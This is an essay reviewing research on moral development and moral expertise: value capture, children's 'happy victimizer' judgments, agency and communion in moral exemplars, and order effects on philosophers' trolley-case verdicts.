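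Knowing where a desire came from doesn't settle whether a person would keep it after reflection, which might turn some ends into means or discard them. Yudkowsky includes elegance among our evolved tastes, and that taste could itself lead someone to simplify their values. Moral values might also be a small and manageable part of what a person values. Someone can love sugar, music and status and still have a single moral principle. The argument also doesn't predict any trend with age, since young and old people inherited their drives from the same ancestors.

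### When a number replaces a value

Some people acquire simple values without reflecting. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a couple on a long European holiday who refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps. They also cancelled dinners when their Fitbits showed that they had missed the day's step goal. He doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

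C. Thi Nguyen defines value capture in three parts. A person has rich values, or is still forming them. They encounter a simplified version of those values in their surroundings, often as a number. That version then dominates their decisions without being adjusted to their own life. Someone who counts steps but regularly asks whether counting is making them healthier has not been captured, because they could still drop the count.

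His main example is American law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that applicants used to compare schools with different missions, which pushed them to ask what they wanted from a legal career. After a magazine began ranking the schools, most applicants aimed for the highest-ranked one. Some were responding sensibly to employers who cared about the ranking, but Espeland and Sauder report that a majority seemed to care about the ranking itself.

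Institutions simplify for good reasons. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family. It covered less ground in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only local people could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a distant official, but a family can't tell from the acreage alone whether they can live on the land.

According to Nguyen, people whose values have been captured lose the chance to adjust those values to their own lives. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to master harder and harder climbs, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He learned from his misery that the goal was wrong for him, so he began looking for elegant climbs instead and came home happy. He accepts that a standard measure is sometimes worth this loss, as when a whole society needs a shared target for vaccination.

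A captured person could look like a perfect case of value systematization. They have one goal in that part of their life and consider little else, and a single number predicts their choices. Nguyen says such people can be wholehearted and energetic, with values that an institution has simplified for them.

Interviews may miss the change because people can go on describing rich values after the values they act on have narrowed. Nguyen imagines an academic who still says that she cares about truth and understanding but judges every article by how often others cite it. Kulveit's divided utilitarians have the opposite problem, since they describe simpler values than the ones they act on.

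Simplification can also be an improvement, as when a person stops caring about a stranger's race. Most of Nguyen's examples concern fitness and careers, so they don't establish how often value capture affects moral values. They still show that we can't tell from the number of values a person holds whether that person has grown wiser or has only stopped noticing things.

### Predictions about experts and exemplars

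If mature moral judgment cannot be reduced to principles, moral experts should agree about cases more readily than about the reasons for their judgments, as Toulmin's commissioners did. Experience with varied cases should improve their judgment more than studying theory does. They may still quote principles, since a principle can, on Dancy's view as reported by Smith (2006) in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, serve as a "reminder" of the importance a feature can have. But they should depart from their principles when a case requires it, and other people should still be able to rely on the experts.

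Finding that experts can't state their rules would be weak evidence for this view, because fluent speakers can't state most rules of grammar either. A better test would be to fit the best short rule to each person's verdicts and count the exceptions. If moral growth compresses judgment into simpler principles, more experienced people should have fewer exceptions. McDowell and Dancy would expect them to have at least as many, provided the cases were varied enough. Everyone might misjudge very strange cases, and some philosophers sympathetic to particularism accept that wide-ranging moral skill can still fail in entirely new circumstances.

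On McDowell's view, moral exemplars should often act on one consideration and feel little conflict, because the situation has silenced the others. They needn't all care most about the same thing, which fits the philosopher Owen Flanagan's idea that there are many kinds of good character. The compression view also predicts quick decisions and short explanations, so a single interview could not distinguish the two views. Researchers would have to follow the same person through many decisions. Someone with one ruling value should keep giving the same reason, whereas someone with the sensitivity McDowell describes might give one reason each time, but a different one when the situation changes.

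## How motives change with age, and what moves moral exemplars

Psychologists have not followed moral exemplars through enough decisions to show whether each has one ruling value or the sensitivity McDowell describes. But they have asked people of many ages what they want and why, and compared winners of national awards with similar people who won none. Most of this evidence still comes from what people say, but much of it is about their own aims, whereas an interview about the Heinz dilemma mainly shows what they think someone else should do.

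### Children who expect a wrongdoer to feel happy

Most four-year-olds say it is wrong to push another child off a swing, but when asked how the child who did the pushing feels, most say he feels good. *Moral Emotions and Moral Motivation Beyond Childhood* (Nunner-Winkler and Sodian, 2020) revisits the pair's first study of this pattern, from 1988, in which 74% of 4-year-olds, 40% of 6-year-olds and 10% of 8-year-olds expected such a wrongdoer to have positive feelings instead of guilt, shame or sympathy. Psychologists now call him the "happy victimizer". *The development of moral emotions and the happy victimizer phenomenon* (Krettenauer, Malti and Sokol, 2008) similarly reports that children don't usually connect wrongdoing with guilt or sadness before they are 6 or 7.

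One explanation is that small children know the rules but don't yet care much about them, which would fit the children who endorsed an equal split of the stickers and then kept most of them. Some children also expect that they themselves would feel good after doing something wrong. In *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, children imagined doing things such as stealing another child's chocolate or pushing someone off a swing. They said the act was not okay in 99% of their answers, but 42% of the feelings they expected to have were positive, and only 40% were negative.

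The answers may instead show what children understand about emotions. By four, children know that people are pleased when they get what they want, and they seem to judge the wrongdoer's feelings by this alone. They know about sympathy, because they expect a bystander to feel it. But until they are about eight, children generally can't explain how one person could be pleased and sorry at once, although two-year-olds already show signs of guilt. If so, children's accounts of a wrongdoer's mind grow from one consideration to several, while their own motives may have been mixed all along.

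The answers are somewhat related to conduct. *When Being Bad Feels Good* cites a meta-analysis of 42 studies, with more than 8,000 people aged 4 to 20, that linked the emotions people expect after wrongdoing to how they behave. According to Nunner-Winkler and Sodian, the link was moderate for antisocial behaviour, small for helpful behaviour, and about equally strong across ages. So the answers are some evidence of people's motives, even if understanding explains much of the change between 4 and 8.

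Some adults give the same kind of answer. When 271 students of economics and business education read about tempting situations at work, between 31% and 49% answered this way. In another study, fewer than 10% of 13- to 19-year-olds expected no bad feelings after acts such as leaving the scene of an accident because they were drunk. The business students read about milder temptations, and nobody asked whether they accepted the rules they were breaking, so some of them may have seen nothing to feel guilty about.

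A project in Munich followed the same people from the age of three or four. At 18 and again at 23, they said what they would do if, for instance, they found something valuable or could protect a friend by letting an innocent person take the blame. They also described how they would feel as the wrongdoer and as the victim. Raters judged how far moral concerns outweighed practical ones:

| Age | Strong moral motivation | Weak moral motivation |
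|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40.3% | 25.6% |
| 23 | 47.1% | 18.3% |

Because the project followed the same people over time, differences between generations can't explain this change. It is a modest shift in how much weight people give to morality, and doesn't show that they acquired or lost any values. Scores at 9 were also a poor guide to later ones. Children who expected more guilt at 9 had slightly weaker moral motivation at 18, with a correlation of −0.21. The researchers measured motivation differently at the two ages, which may explain this. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian also suggest that the childhood scores may reflect how quickly a child's understanding develops, and if so, a six-year-old happy victimizer is often only slightly behind other children in that understanding.

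### From other people's approval to one's own ideals

Two people can care about honesty for different reasons. Krettenauer and Victor (2017), in *Why Be Moral?*, interviewed 252 people aged 14 to 65 in Ontario. Each person chose the 12 to 15 qualities from a list of 80 that best defined a highly moral person. They then placed these on a diagram of three nested circles, with the most important in the middle, separately for family, work or school, and the wider community. Interviewers asked why the qualities in the middle mattered so much.

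Krettenauer and Victor classed a reason as external if it was about staying out of trouble, gaining something or making a good impression. They classed it as internal if it was about other people's welfare, setting an example, or the kind of person or community the speaker admired. Many people said that honesty keeps relationships going, which could be external or internal, so those answers had their own category. The table shows the average number of each kind of reason people gave per diagram.

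| Age | External | Relationships | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–18 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 19–25 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 26–45 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 46–65 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

External reasons became less common with age and internal ones more common, mostly before the mid-twenties. The effect is small, with age accounting for about 8% of the variation in external reasons and 5% in internal ones. The people also belonged to different generations, which could explain some of the difference.

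An internal reason can be about the speaker's own character rather than concern for someone else. Only 4.8% of answers were about other people's welfare, whereas 15.6% were about being the sort of person the speaker wanted to be. Someone who returned the banknote because she wanted to be honest would have an internal motive, even if she hardly thought about the man who dropped it. Self-interest was the most common kind of answer, at 32.2%.

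Krettenauer and Victor also counted how many qualities people put in the middle of the diagram. People put six or seven there on average. Older people put more there, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.28 depending on the context, although they had not chosen more qualities to begin with. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people come to care about fewer things, because the exercise did not separate ends from means. The list included both "honest" and "truthful", and a person could value ten such qualities for a single reason.

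Studies of teenagers suggest that external reasons for acting morally weaken first. *What Develops in Moral Identities?* (Krettenauer and Hertz, 2015) describes research that followed 13- to 19-year-olds for a year. Their external motivation fell, but their internal motivation did not change noticeably. A second study, of 15- to 17-year-olds, found a similar pattern, mainly because the older ones felt less need to live up to other people's expectations. Growth at this age may therefore consist of losing a motive. For example, a girl who returns money both because it belongs to someone else and because her mother is watching could later return it only for the first reason.

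Krettenauer and Hertz found that several large surveys and two longitudinal studies showed no rise in the overall strength of moral identity during the teenage years. The evidence for adults conflicts. Krettenauer and Hertz cite an interview study of people aged 14 to 65 that found no link with age, while Krettenauer and Victor cite a 2016 analysis covering the same ages in which moral values became steadily more important with age.

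People's values do seem to change with age in how much they depend on the setting. In a large study of Israeli and German adolescents, 16-year-olds' values varied more between home, school and their role as citizens than 11-year-olds' did. Among adults the trend reverses. The older people in the interview study gave moral values more similar importance across family, work and community, and some explained that these values defined them everywhere. Knowing the setting therefore helps more in predicting what a teenager will care about than what his grandmother will. The number of dimensions again seems to rise and then fall, as it did for judgments about the banknote, although no study has yet followed the same people through both the rise and the fall.

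### What people want success for

The psychologists Lawrence Walker and Jeremy Frimer group motives broadly into agency, which covers power and achievement, and communion, which covers care for particular people and for people in general. In Krettenauer and Hertz's summary of the theory, people ordinarily work either for their own goals or for other people's. They can settle the conflict between the two by putting one first, or they can reconcile them by fulfilling their own ambitions through helping others. Walker and Frimer regard reconciliation as the mark of moral maturity.

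Walker and Frimer (2015), in *Developmental Trajectories of Agency and Communion in Moral Motivation*, looked for signs of this in 140 Canadians in four age groups (8–12, 14–18, 20–28 and 35–45). Interviewers asked about various parts of everyday life and then asked what each aim was for, so that coders could separate means from ends. If a student wants top marks to become a nurse, and wants to become a nurse to look after people, her marks are an agentic means to a communal end. If she wants to become a nurse because people look up to nurses, both the means and the end are agentic.

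People's means were mainly agentic at every age, as one would expect, since almost any plan requires some skill or influence. Their ends changed much more. The youngest group's ends were mainly agentic, but the gap between agency and communion narrowed with age, and the oldest group's ends were about equally divided between the two. People also became more likely to use agentic means for communal ends.

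This is the most direct evidence so far on whether terminal values change, and on this measure they become more mixed with age. The typical child wants to do well for its own sake. The typical forty-year-old still wants that, but also wants other people to do well and uses some of her own success to help them.

There are other ways to explain the result. Coders treat the last answer in a chain as the person's end goal, and adults may have learned that "to help people" stops further questions. A nine-year-old who says he wants to win may not know what to add. Many people between 35 and 45 also have children, so their communal ends may come from parenthood more than from moral growth. A childless group of the same age would help separate the two. Walker and Frimer also interviewed each person at only one age, so the oldest group may already have been more communal at eight than today's children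 are.

### Ambition in people who win medals

In 1992 Anne Colby, who had led the main test of Kohlberg's scoring, and William Damon published interviews with 23 Americans known for their moral commitment over many years. Colby and Damon wrote, in a passage Krettenauer and Hertz quote, that exemplars "seamlessly integrate their moral commitment with their personal concerns". Doing what was right was also what the exemplars wanted for themselves, and they acted with great certainty and little hesitation.

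McDowell would expect a virtuous person to act this way, but someone with a single ruling value would act the same way. Colby and Damon also had no comparison group, and they only met these people after their decades of service. They thought moral goals lead to moral actions, which then strengthen the goals, so the unity they saw may partly result from the lives these people had led.

Walker and Frimer added a comparison group in 2007. They compared 50 winners of two Canadian awards, one for risking one's life to save somebody and one for long service as a volunteer, with 50 people of similar background. The groups differed on 7 of 14 personality measures, all of which concerned how people told their life stories. The award winners' stories contained 68% more agency and 82% more communion. Both kinds of winner also tended to find some good in bad events, and they remembered secure relationships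 and helpful people from childhood.

Walker has argued that these differences probably came before the good deeds, since an award should change how people describe their traits more easily than how they tell their life stories. The argument is not conclusive, because award winners have many occasions to tell their stories to audiences who like to hear how they began, and this could change the stories too.

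High scores on both motives could mean that the winners were simply more motivated in general. In 2011 Frimer, Walker and others checked whether 25 of the volunteers connected agency and communion. Someone who often talks about both success and helping will sometimes mention them together by chance, so the researchers compared the overlap with what chance would produce. The volunteers connected the two motives more often than chance predicted, and the comparison group did not. A general tendency towards complex thinking did not explain the difference.

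The finding depends on how researchers define and analyse the motives. It appeared when they defined agency as promoting one's own interests and communion as promoting other people's, but not when they defined them as feeling separate from others and feeling close to them. It also appeared only when they looked for connections within each person's thinking, not when they compared total scores across people, which is the more usual method. Both choices are reasonable, but other researchers need to replicate the result.

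### Means and ends in famous lives

When a person has two motives, either one can serve the other. A politician might use her influence to open a clinic, or open a clinic to gain influence. In 2012, Frimer, Walker and others tried to tell these cases apart by studying famous people of the past century. Social scientists rated the moral character of figures whom *Time* magazine had listed as influential. The researchers then compared the speeches and interviews of 15 highly rated figures, such as Nelson Mandela and Mother Teresa, with those of 15 poorly rated ones, such as Adolf Hitler and Kim Jong Il.

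Both groups talked a great deal about power and achievement as means to an end. The poorly rated figures mostly wanted them to gain more power and achievement, while the admired figures overwhelmingly presented them as ways to benefit others.

Speeches are risky evidence of motives. Advisers may write them, and leaders have good reason to claim that they seek power for the people's sake. Despite this incentive, the coders found a lot of agency in the ends of the poorly rated group. But the raters knew these figures partly through their public statements, so the ratings and the coding may both reflect the same public image.

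Reputations also change. The admired group included Aung San Suu Kyi, who in 2019 defended Myanmar in court against accusations of genocide. Political bias among the raters is a smaller worry. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Common Moral Foundations*, Frimer, Biesanz and colleagues (2013) found that people on the left and right draw on shared moral concerns when they judge influential figures. Their research included 177 American professors.

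William Dunlop, Walker and a colleague studied young exemplars in 2013. Young adults tended to keep agency and communion separate, which suggests that the two motives conflict especially sharply at that age. Young exemplars used agency equally for agentic and communal ends, while their peers used it mainly to gain more agency. The researchers left out about two goals per person that they couldn't classify as either means or ends, which supports Ngo's doubt that all motives divide cleanly into the two.

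Together, the studies give this picture:

| Group | Main means | Main ends |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 8–12 | Agency | Agency |
| Young adults in the comparison group | Agency | Agency |
| Young exemplars | Agency | Agency and communion equally |
| Adults aged 35–45 | Agency | Agency and communion about equally |
| Poorly rated famous figures | Agency | Agency |
| Admired famous figures | Agency | Communion |

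The rows of the table come from different people and different kinds of material, and nobody has followed an ordinary adult who became a moral exemplar like Mandela. The table therefore doesn't establish that there is a single path from childhood to exemplar, or that young exemplars are a couple of decades ahead of everyone else on it.

### One kind of good person or several

If Kohlberg was right that there is only one virtue, exemplars should resemble each other in that virtue. Another old idea is that a truly good person has all the virtues, so exemplars should score highly on all of them. Flanagan's view allows for several kinds of good character, each with its own strengths. Walker, Frimer and Dunlop tested these possibilities in 2010 by comparing 50 winners of the bravery and caring awards with 50 matched people.

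They used cluster analysis, which groups people by the similarity of their whole profiles. Averages can hide such groups. If half the winners were very warm but only average in thoughtfulness, and the other half were very thoughtful but only average in warmth, the average winner would look fairly warm and fairly thoughtful, even though no individual winner fit that description.

The winners fell into three clusters:

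- **Communal** exemplars put relationships first and cared about the next generation.
- **Deliberative** exemplars reasoned in sophisticated ways about morality and knowledge, and wanted to develop themselves.
- **Ordinary** exemplars had much the same personalities as other people.

The ordinary group acted in exemplary ways despite having unremarkable personality profiles, which is a problem for the idea that exemplars need every virtue. Some of them may have been in the right place in an emergency, as psychologists who stress situations would expect. The differences between the clusters also count against the idea of a single ideal personality. Only one cluster stood out for the kind of reasoning that Kohlberg measured, so elaborate moral thought can lead to exemplary conduct but is not required for it.

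The result is weaker evidence about principles, because winners with different personalities could share a principle, and each winner could also have a single, different ruling principle. Cluster analysis will divide almost any set of people into groups, and with only 50 winners the boundaries could easily move in a new sample. The broad conclusion that exemplars vary is therefore more reliable than the conclusion that they fall into three groups.

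### More motives under fewer ends

The exemplar studies support both sides of the dispute about simplicity because they measure different things. The award winners expressed more agency and more communion than other people, and the volunteers connected the two more often, so in these respects their motivation was richer and better integrated. But the admired famous figures had a simpler set of ends, with communion as the highest and ambition as a means to it.

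This resembles the compression view's prediction that people come to want as a means what they once wanted for its own sake. The person is still ambitious, and so may have as many motives as before, but the ambition now serves another goal. The studies provide no evidence that exemplars make this change by finding a general principle that explains their earlier values. They may instead have come to care more about certain people, or found work in which ambition was useful to others.

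"Fewer ends" also means less than it seems to, because the coders had only two main categories. An exemplar could have a dozen terminal values and still be coded as having one. Communion, for example, covers both love for one's family and concern for humanity, which can conflict badly. A campaigner deciding whether to miss her daughter's birthday to speak at a rally has communal motives on both sides, and the choice is still hard. Someone like Ross, who wants to keep a promise even when breaking it would do as much good, has an end that fits neither category well.

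The way researchers choose exemplars may explain why agency remains so prominent. Committees give medals to people who get things done, and a magazine chooses people for its list because they are influential. Neither is likely to choose a man who spends twenty years looking after his sick brother. Dunlop and his colleagues set aside people with strong communion and little agency, on the grounds that they feel for others but seldom act. It is not known whether quiet carers combine the two motives or never had much ambition.

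It is also unclear whether ambition becomes a means of helping others or just happens to favour the same actions as concern for them. For Colby and Damon's exemplars, personal fulfilment and moral commitment coincided, and as long as they do, a person with both ends behaves like a person with one. The difference would show if the two conflicted, for example if the founder of a charity learned that someone else would run it better. If she wanted success only for the sake of the people it helps, she should be glad to hand it over. If she also wanted success for itself, she might still hand it over, but with some regret.

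## What training and experience in ethics do to moral judgment

Moral exemplars earn the name by what they do. Other people count as moral experts because they have studied ethics or dealt with many hard cases. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, argue that good conduct and good judgment about moral questions are different accomplishments, and that a person can have one without the other. It helps to divide the second group again, which gives three kinds of supposed expert:

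- **The skilled agent** acts well, and may be unable to say how.
- **The professional**, such as a hospital ethics consultant, helps people decide what to do in difficult cases.
- **The philosopher** builds theories and looks for mistakes in other people's.

Training in ethics could make moral thinking more detailed or simpler, depending on the work people do. A clinical ethics consultant may have only a few days to advise on one patient, and the job rewards knowing how cases differ. A philosopher can spend years on whether a principle has exceptions, and this work often rewards a short theory that covers every case.

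Many philosophers think their training helps them both analyze moral questions and judge what is right in particular cases. Bina and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 philosophers from almost 100 countries. Almost 40% said that philosophers have superior analytical skills on moral matters, and almost 50% said that philosophers know better what is right on particular occasions.

### More knowledge and fewer steps

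Much of what psychologists know about expertise comes from chess. In the early 1970s William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. His general memory was ordinary, but he had learned to see familiar groups of pieces as units. Simon estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of these patterns, and these let him spot a good move at a glance.

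Narvaez and Lapsley (2005), in *The Psychological Foundations of Everyday Morality and Moral Expertise*, apply this research to ethics. On their account, moral experts have more and better organised schemas than novices, and they know when their knowledge applies. Novices work slowly through simple rules and get overwhelmed by detail, while experts notice what matters and ignore the rest.

Suppose a family asks a hospital not to tell an elderly woman that she has cancer. A trainee ethics consultant lists the patient's right to know, the family's wishes, the harm the news might do and the hospital's policy, and can't see how to choose between them. A colleague who has met fifty such families starts by asking how much the patient has said she wants to know. That single question draws on what the colleague learned from those families, which would take far longer to write out than the trainee's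 list.

So as people become experts, the number of considerations they consciously go through can fall while the description length of their judgment grows.

Narvaez and Lapsley use this research against an assumption shared by Kohlberg's followers and domain theorists, that conduct is moral only if the person acts on an explicit moral judgment. Nucci had defended the assumption with the example of a student who volunteers at a soup kitchen to get into a good college. He argued that we can't call such volunteering moral unless we know the motive. Narvaez and Lapsley reply that people do most things without deliberating, so his test would exclude most everyday conduct. They are right that a good act doesn't require deliberation. But Nucci's question about motive remains, because someone who now volunteers out of habit could have formed the habit either to help people or to get into college.

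### Leaving the rules behind

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, gave a similar account of ethical skill in the early 1990s. They thought learners pass through five stages, from novice to expert. For example, a new driver changes gear at a fixed speed because the instructor said so. Later she also listens to the engine, and eventually she changes gear without thinking.

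In their moral example, a child learns never to lie. A killer asks where the child's friend is, the child answers truthfully, and the friend dies. The child regrets this and adopts a looser rule, that one may lie when the truth would seriously hurt someone. That rule also leads to regret in some cases. With enough experience, the person tells the truth or lies as the situation requires, without consulting a rule. The brothers concluded that Kohlberg had the order wrong, and that people reason from principles while they are still learning or when a situation is so unfamiliar that intuition fails them.

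This reverses the sequence Ngo describes. The child starts with one short rule, adds exceptions, and ends with a skill that nobody can write down. The view resembles McDowell's account of the virtuous person and has the same weakness, since people may follow rules they can't state.

A more serious difficulty is that moral learners get poor feedback. Chess players find out that a move was bad by losing, and drivers hear the gears grind when they shift badly. According to Narvaez and Lapsley, experts usually study theory alongside practice, put in about ten thousand hours, and learn from mentors who tell them precisely what works. Ethics offers little such correction. Narvaez and Gleason (2007), in *The Relation of Moral Judgment Development and Educational Experience to Recall*, call moral reasoning an "ill-structured" domain. Experts may all want an ethical decision but disagree about what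 the problem is, how to tackle it and whether they have solved it.

The Dreyfus brothers relied on regret and satisfaction to correct moral judgment. But a slave owner who felt no regret would only have become more skilled at running his plantation. We should therefore expect long experience to make moral judgment faster and more detailed, but we can be much less sure that experience improves it.

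### What trained readers remember

Narvaez and Gleason studied what training adds by asking 87 people to read five texts and then write down what they remembered. Some were stories into which the researchers had inserted fragments of moral arguments from different Kohlberg stages. In one, a poor woman with three children receives an insurance payment that is too large, and nobody would find out if she kept it. The other texts were a newspaper editorial about euthanasia, a report about a man who confessed to murder after 20 years, and a story with no moral content. Afterwards everyone took the Defining Issues Test.

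The readers were undergraduates, students at a Lutheran seminary, and graduate students in philosophy or political science. The last three rows of the table show how many standard deviations each group was above or below the average for all readers.

| | Undergraduates | Seminarians | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 37 | 34 | 16 |
| Average postconventional score (maximum 95) | 43.8 | 51.6 | 62.0 |
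| Share of the non-moral story recalled | 42% | 40% | 43% |
| Recall of stage 1 arguments | 0.43 | −0.24 | −0.49 |
| Recall of stage 4 arguments | −0.41 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Recall of stage 5 arguments | −0.45 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

The graduate students remembered the most advanced arguments better. They did not simply have better memories, since the groups remembered the non-moral story about equally well, and they were no older than the seminarians. The undergraduates reported more stage 1 arguments, which concern obedience and punishment, including some that readers had added to the stories.

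Education made no significant difference to how well people recalled arguments from stages 2 and 3, which concern private interests and close relationships. The graduate students had kept those considerations and could also take in others that most undergraduates missed. Apart from the decline in arguments about punishment, training seems to have widened the range of considerations these readers could use. This is evidence against the idea that study leaves people with fewer things to think about, but it doesn't show how many things they care about for their own sake.

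The study can't show that the courses caused the difference. People who enjoy abstract arguments are more likely to become graduate students in philosophy, and the sample included only 16 graduate students. People with high scores on the Defining Issues Test also remembered more stage 5 arguments than others with the same education, so something besides formal training affected what people remembered.

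### Moral reasoning in medical school

Some studies have found that medical students' moral reasoning doesn't keep improving, although students usually make large gains on the Defining Issues Test during college. Donnie Self and colleagues (1993), in *The moral development of medical students*, gave Kohlberg's interview to 20 students at the beginning and end of a four-year course. Their average score rose by 18.5 points on a scale where a full stage is 100 points, but the increase was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out ordinary growth.

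For *Changes in students' moral development during medical school* (2003), Johane Patenaude and colleagues interviewed 54 students at the University of Sherbrooke in Quebec in their first year and again at the end of their third. The students' average stage of moral development hardly changed, but a finer score, which takes account of all the stages a student uses, fell significantly.

Long hours and a strict hierarchy may discourage medical students from questioning what their seniors do. Kohlberg's interview may also fail to measure what they learn, since a student can become much better at talking to dying patients without reasoning differently about the Heinz dilemma. A third possibility is that training in one tradition or one institution's norms could add a great deal of moral knowledge without changing a person's stage. Narvaez and Gleason's seminarians preferred stage 4 arguments,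 and their courses taught them one moral tradition, whereas the graduate students learned to compare several. Medical students are also joining an institution with its own norms.

A lower score is therefore not a sign that values have become simpler. Doctors in many countries learn ethics from four principles set out by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: respect for a patient's choices, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. No principle always comes first, so a doctor has to weigh them in each case, much as Ross recommended. Four principles are easier to remember than hundreds of rulings, but learning them doesn't teach students how to weigh them.

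### One theory each, but no shared theory

If studying ethics led people towards a single principle, specialists should increasingly agree on it. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the best available check, a 2020 survey completed by 1,785 (23%) of the 7,685 philosophers invited worldwide. Respondents could support more than one of three families of moral theory: deontology, consequentialism, and virtue ethics, which starts from good character.

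| Theory | Accept or lean towards it | Accept or lean towards it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |

About two-thirds of these philosophers chose exactly one theory (the sum of the last column), and about 15% gave a combined answer. A few dozen more wrote in an alternative, including 31 who named pluralism and 23 who named particularism.

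So most philosophers have a favourite theory, but the profession as a whole does not. Someone who accepts a single theory may also recognise more than one value. Ross was a deontologist who recognised seven duties. Consequentialists hold that people should produce the best results, but may think that several things make results good. On the survey's question about what makes a life go well, 53% favoured an "objective list", on which things such as knowledge and friendship can benefit people whether or not they want them. Only 13% thought that pleasure or other experiences were all that mattered. On a question about moral principles, 55% of respondents leaned towards the view that morality rests on them and 34% towards particularism.

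These figures cover philosophers of every kind, and only 358 of them named normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right or wrong, as a speciality. Ethicists might agree with one another more than the totals suggest. About 49% of those specialists thought it wrong to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, close to the 45% of all respondents who thought so.

Philosophers haven't come to agree over time either. Among those in leading departments, support for each of the three moral theories shifted by no more than about three percentage points relative to the others between 2009 and 2020. Bourget and Chalmers also looked at people who answered both surveys and found that most shifts across all the questions were below two points. They take this as a sign that philosophers seldom change their minds. However, these are net figures, so shifts in opposite directions would cancel out.

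The survey also included the two standard trolley cases. Sixty-three per cent said that one ought to divert the trolley, but only 22% said that one ought to push the man off the footbridge. At least two in five philosophers therefore endorsed sacrificing one life to save five in the first case but not in the second. Their morality can't consist only of "save the greater number", but they may have another principle that separates the cases.

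### Which trolley comes first

The usual candidate for that principle is the doctrine of double effect. It holds that harming someone as a means to a good end, as in the footbridge case, is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. A philosopher who judged by this doctrine should give the same verdicts whichever case came first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. People who read the footbridge case first tended to condemn pushing, and then to condemn flipping the switch as well. Those who read the switch case first usually accepted flipping the switch but still condemned pushing. The effect was no smaller among people with a doctorate in philosophy who specialised in ethics or considered it an area of competence.

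At the end of the experiment, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers who had seen the switch case first accepted it, compared with 46% of those who had seen the footbridge case first. The researchers had also varied the order of a pair of cases about moral luck, like the one about two reckless drivers. Among ethicists, 62% endorsed the doctrine when both pairs came in the order that encouraged people to see a difference, compared with 29% when both came in the reverse order. Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophers often choose a principle to justify verdicts they have already reached in some other way.

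One particularist objected that moral philosophers should adjust their principles to fit their judgments about cases. Schwitzgebel answered that the judgments had shifted because of the order of the cases, which no philosopher would defend as a reason. This reply is convincing about the judgments, but the finding about principles has not held up well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the experiment with 497 philosophers and 921 academics from other fields in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They found that 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switch case first and 62% after seeing it second, which is no real difference.

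The order of the cases did affect judgments again in the new experiment, which paired the switch case with either the footbridge case or a version in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated their two cases as equally good or bad when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second. The researchers told half of all participants to think about other versions of each case and made them wait before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order influenced them just as much. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less influenced by the order than the rest.

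Wording also affected answers to another set of problems, in which participants chose between a programme that would save some people for certain and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. When the options were worded in terms of how many would die, 79% of philosophers took the gamble, compared with 32% when the same options were worded in terms of how many would be saved. Among other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

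Training may protect people from some of these effects, but the philosophers' advantage, if any, is small. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five of the effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, a man on a pier can make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. Philosophers showed no significant difference. Across all five scenarios, however, the size of the effects did not differ significantly between the two groups, and Wiegmann accepted that the laypeople's result for the shark scenario would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests.

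When the order of two stories influences an ethicist's verdicts, those verdicts become harder to compress, because an accurate description would have to add "unless she has just read about the footbridge". But order is not a moral consideration, so its influence doesn't make her values richer than her theory suggests. Some of the complexity in people's moral judgments may come from influences like this rather than from additional values.

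Consequentialism, the simplest theory, did not seem to make people's judgments steadier either. Schwitzgebel recalled that ethicists who broadly agreed with it had tended to show larger order effects than those who favoured deontology or virtue ethics. Yet the order of the cases should have least influence on someone who judges each one only by its results. He was describing a trend from memory, so this is weak evidence.

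All these experiments used invented emergencies, and none tested hospital consultants on the sort of case they see every week. If expertise depends on familiar patterns, as it does in chess, trolley problems may not draw on the consultants' expertise. This explanation is less convincing for philosophers, many of whom have taught the trolley problem for years. In the larger experiment, 77% of the philosophers said they already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect.

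### What ethicists do at dinner

Ancient philosophers often studied ethics to become better people. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) suggests that many modern ethicists still share this aim, even if they mostly write about theory. To see whether studying ethics has this effect, Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments (*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, 2014). They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. For some of these, they could also check what people had actually done.

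The ethicists held stricter views than the other professors on some of the eight questions, but they did not clearly behave better on any of them. The gap between views and behaviour was widest over food. Sixty per cent of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors outside philosophy. But the three groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported eating meat at their last evening meal (Schwitzgebel, 2012).

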